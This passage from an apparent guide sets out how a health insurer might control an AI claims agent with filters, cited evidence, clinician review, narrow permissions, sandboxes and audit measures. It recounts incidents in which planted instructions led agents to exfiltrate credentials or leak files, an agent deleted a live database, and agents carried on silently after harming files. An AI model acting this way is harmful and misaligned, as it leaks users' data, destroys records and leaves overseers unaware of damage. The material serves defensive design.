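These results suggest that an insurer should pass warnings from one check to the next, but not reassurances. For example, Dr Brandt's screen should show the two later physiotherapy sessions, but not a green tick for "request filter passed". This won't fully solve the problem, because a reviewer who knows about the filter may treat the absence of a warning as a reassurance.

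Passing tests can reassure reviewers in the same way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced programmers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Citations can also reassure reviewers, since even random or broken links raised readers' trust.

Citations may have only a modest effect on reviewers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers with various indicators of confidence or sources. The indicators had only small effects on how people rated the answers, and people were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw. But the experiment measured people's opinions of the answers, not whether they would approve them, so it doesn't show how many wrong refusals a clinician would sign because the draft had citations.

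### How one check can help another

Good evidence can also improve a review. In Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke a rule set by the user. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
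|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact values in the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The values, the user's rule and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers with the last screen approved fewer than half as many unsafe actions as those with the short description, but they took twice as long. Most of the improvement came from having more facts. Linking the facts to the consequence may have helped further, but after adjustment the results could be anywhere from 20 points better to four points worse than with the plain log.

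A cited passage can therefore save time for a reviewer who would otherwise search a log, but reading it takes extra time for one who would otherwise not look at any evidence.

A filter can make up for the extra review time by sending fewer cases to reviewers. If each review takes twice as long, the same staff can keep up as long as the filter settles about half the cases. With OpenAI's Auto-review, Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval, according to Trębacz and colleagues.

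The idea that reviewers read more carefully when the queue is short is still largely an assumption. The strongest quantitative support for it comes from Turan's simulation, and Turan lists a study with real reviewers as the obvious next step.

### Alvarez's claim, from request to letter

Suppose Osei asks the agent to assess Alvarez's claim for a back scan and to refuse it if it doesn't meet the policy's requirements. The agent wrongly concludes that Alvarez has had only four weeks of physiotherapy.

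| Control | What it adds | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request filter | Confirms that Osei has an open claim for Alvarez, and keeps Osei out of Nair's file | A database lookup, and a delay for staff whose assignments are out of date | The wrong number of weeks, because Osei's request is proper |
| Citation requirement | Finds that a letter from 3 September can't support "only four weeks" in October, and finds the two later sessions | A few seconds per letter, and some sound letters stopped by mistake | Sessions that never reached the insurer's records |
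| Review gate | Puts the conflict in front of a clinician who can reject the refusal | About two minutes of Dr Brandt's time, and a wait for Alvarez | Anything Dr Brandt overlooks |

The request filter protects Nair's privacy here but doesn't help correct the refusal. Only the citation requirement and the review gate can catch the miscounted weeks, so multiplying the error rates of all three controls would be meaningless.

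Even those two may miss the same cases. Suppose 50 of the insurer's 500 daily refusals are wrong and the citation requirement stops 40 of them. If Dr Brandt catches 60% of wrong refusals in general, multiplying the two miss rates gives four wrong refusals that go out each day. But in Anthropic's trial, people caught the dangerous commands that auto mode had missed at only 38% of the rate at which they caught dangerous commands in general. If Dr Brandt's rate fell as much, nearly eight would go out. The ratio comes from coding and may not apply to medical claims, but it shows how an insurer could underestimate its errors by about half.

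No control can find sessions that are missing from the insurer's records, but the insurer could tell Alvarez what it is about to decide and give her a few days to send anything missing. The wait must be short because her appointment is on 14 October, and a long delay could make her miss the scan, just as a refusal could.

Another gap appears when several permitted steps add up to a forbidden result. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file, and the tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

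A monitor built to catch this tracks which records each file came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 test violations. When it also blocked actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The insurer could use the same method to detect when a spreadsheet for the finance team contains physiotherapy notes.

### Limits that need less judgement

Each of these checks has to judge a case correctly. An insurer can also limit the damage from a wrong judgement:

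| Measure | Example at the insurer | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can add entries to a medical record but not delete them | Harm from actions the agent still needs |
| Isolated test environment | A new version of the agent practises on invented patients | Mistakes that appear only in real cases |
| Spending limit | The agent can pay out at most $20,000 an hour | Wrong payments below the limit |
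| Delayed execution | A payment to a new account waits 24 hours | Harm that nobody notices during the wait |
| Undo | Staff can restore an earlier version of a record | Harm outside the insurer's own systems |

Narrow permissions would have stopped the agent from deleting the physiotherapy entry as a duplicate. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a setting in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, that lets the agent read and change files but not delete them.

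Permissions also work when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among routine steps, an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the user had supplied the instruction, a check of the user's intent had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped this, such as blocking the outside connection or keeping the file out of the agent's reach.

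A permission can be broader than it looks. Cowork needed to connect to Anthropic's servers to work. Instructions in a planted file led the agent to upload the user's documents to those servers with an attacker's access key, which put the documents in the attacker's account. Anthropic now blocks requests that don't carry the session's own key.

Agents also tend to accumulate permissions. Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" click widens what an agent may do, and that products offer no systematic way to narrow it again. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's write access to live systems during development work. AWS advises companies to prohibit standing approvals for riskier operations, or to make reviewers renew them at set intervals.

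Isolation can replace many approvals. When Anthropic put Claude Code's commands in a sandbox like the one Codex uses, permission prompts fell by 84%. But Anthropic warns that any set-up with network access can still leak data the agent can read. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows connections to expected addresses, blocks those it doesn't want Codex to reach and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Isolation can also make an agent harder to watch. For example, Cowork's sealed environment kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers.

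A spending limit caps the loss from a fault at

maximum loss = hourly limit × hours until someone stops it

If the hourly limit is $20,000 and a fault runs for three hours, the insurer loses at most $60,000. The limit works whether the cause is an attacker, a software fault or an honest mistake. The insurer also needs an alarm, because a low rate of wrong payments could stay below the limit for months.

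Delaying an action helps only if someone checks it during the delay. If an agent proposes to pay $48,000 to a clinic's new bank account, the insurer could notify the clinic through the contact details already on file and wait a day before paying. The clinic is more likely than a payment clerk to know whether it has changed banks.

Undo likewise depends on someone noticing the harm. Among the reports of file misuse where Zhong and colleagues could tell what the user knew, 10% of users noticed the harm only later and 8% remained unaware. Users cannot rely on the agent to alert them either, because in 68% of the reports that recorded its reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The saved versions must also be kept where the agent cannot alter or delete them. Git, the usual version-control software, keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

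An insurer can use these measures instead of a review when the agent doesn't need the dangerous power, or when staff will notice a mistake quickly and can reverse it completely and easily. Moving a claim to the wrong queue is one such mistake. A decision to refuse treatment still needs a review, because it requires medical judgement and some laws reserve it for a clinician.

A disclosure can't be undone, so the insurer has to prevent it by denying the agent access to the file or by holding the outgoing message until someone has checked it.

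### What to measure

An insurer shouldn't judge its controls by how busy or confident reviewers are. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a study of 36 people who oversaw coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

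The catch rate on seeded tests is a more direct measure. The insurer should plant some errors before the automatic checks, to test the whole system, and others known to pass them, to test what Dr Brandt adds. For a reviewer who works behind a filter, the relevant figure in Anthropic's trial is 5.2% rather than 13.6%. If the automatic checks stop 89% of planted errors, the insurer would need to plant about 900 for 100 to reach a reviewer. It is easier to reuse errors that have slipped through before, with the names and dates changed.

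The share of overrides that later prove right is also useful. Suppose Dr Brandt overturns 40 refusals in a month. A second clinician could judge those cases without knowing what the agent or Dr Brandt decided, and might agree with 30 of the overrides. The number of overrides alone is hard to interpret, because a low count could mean that the agent is accurate or that Dr Brandt has stopped reading the refusals. The second clinician should therefore also judge a sample of the refusals that Dr Brandt approved.

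The insurer should measure the share of legitimate requests that the request filter stops for each team, because a low overall average can hide a team that can barely work. People who gave up may not complain, so someone has to follow up on a random sample of stopped requests. OpenAI tracks how often users override Auto-review and which commands Auto-review flags most, which can help identify a rule that blocks ordinary work.

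A clinician could audit citations by picking 100 key conclusions at random from sent letters, opening the sources and searching for contrary evidence. If six conclusions are unsupported, the true rate is probably between 3% and 12%.

Averages are especially misleading for waiting times. If 450 patients wait one minute for a review and 50 wait two days, the average is almost five hours, which no patient experienced. The insurer should also track how long the slowest tenth of cases take. When waiting times improve, it should check the catch rate for the same month, because reviewers can shorten the queue by reading less.
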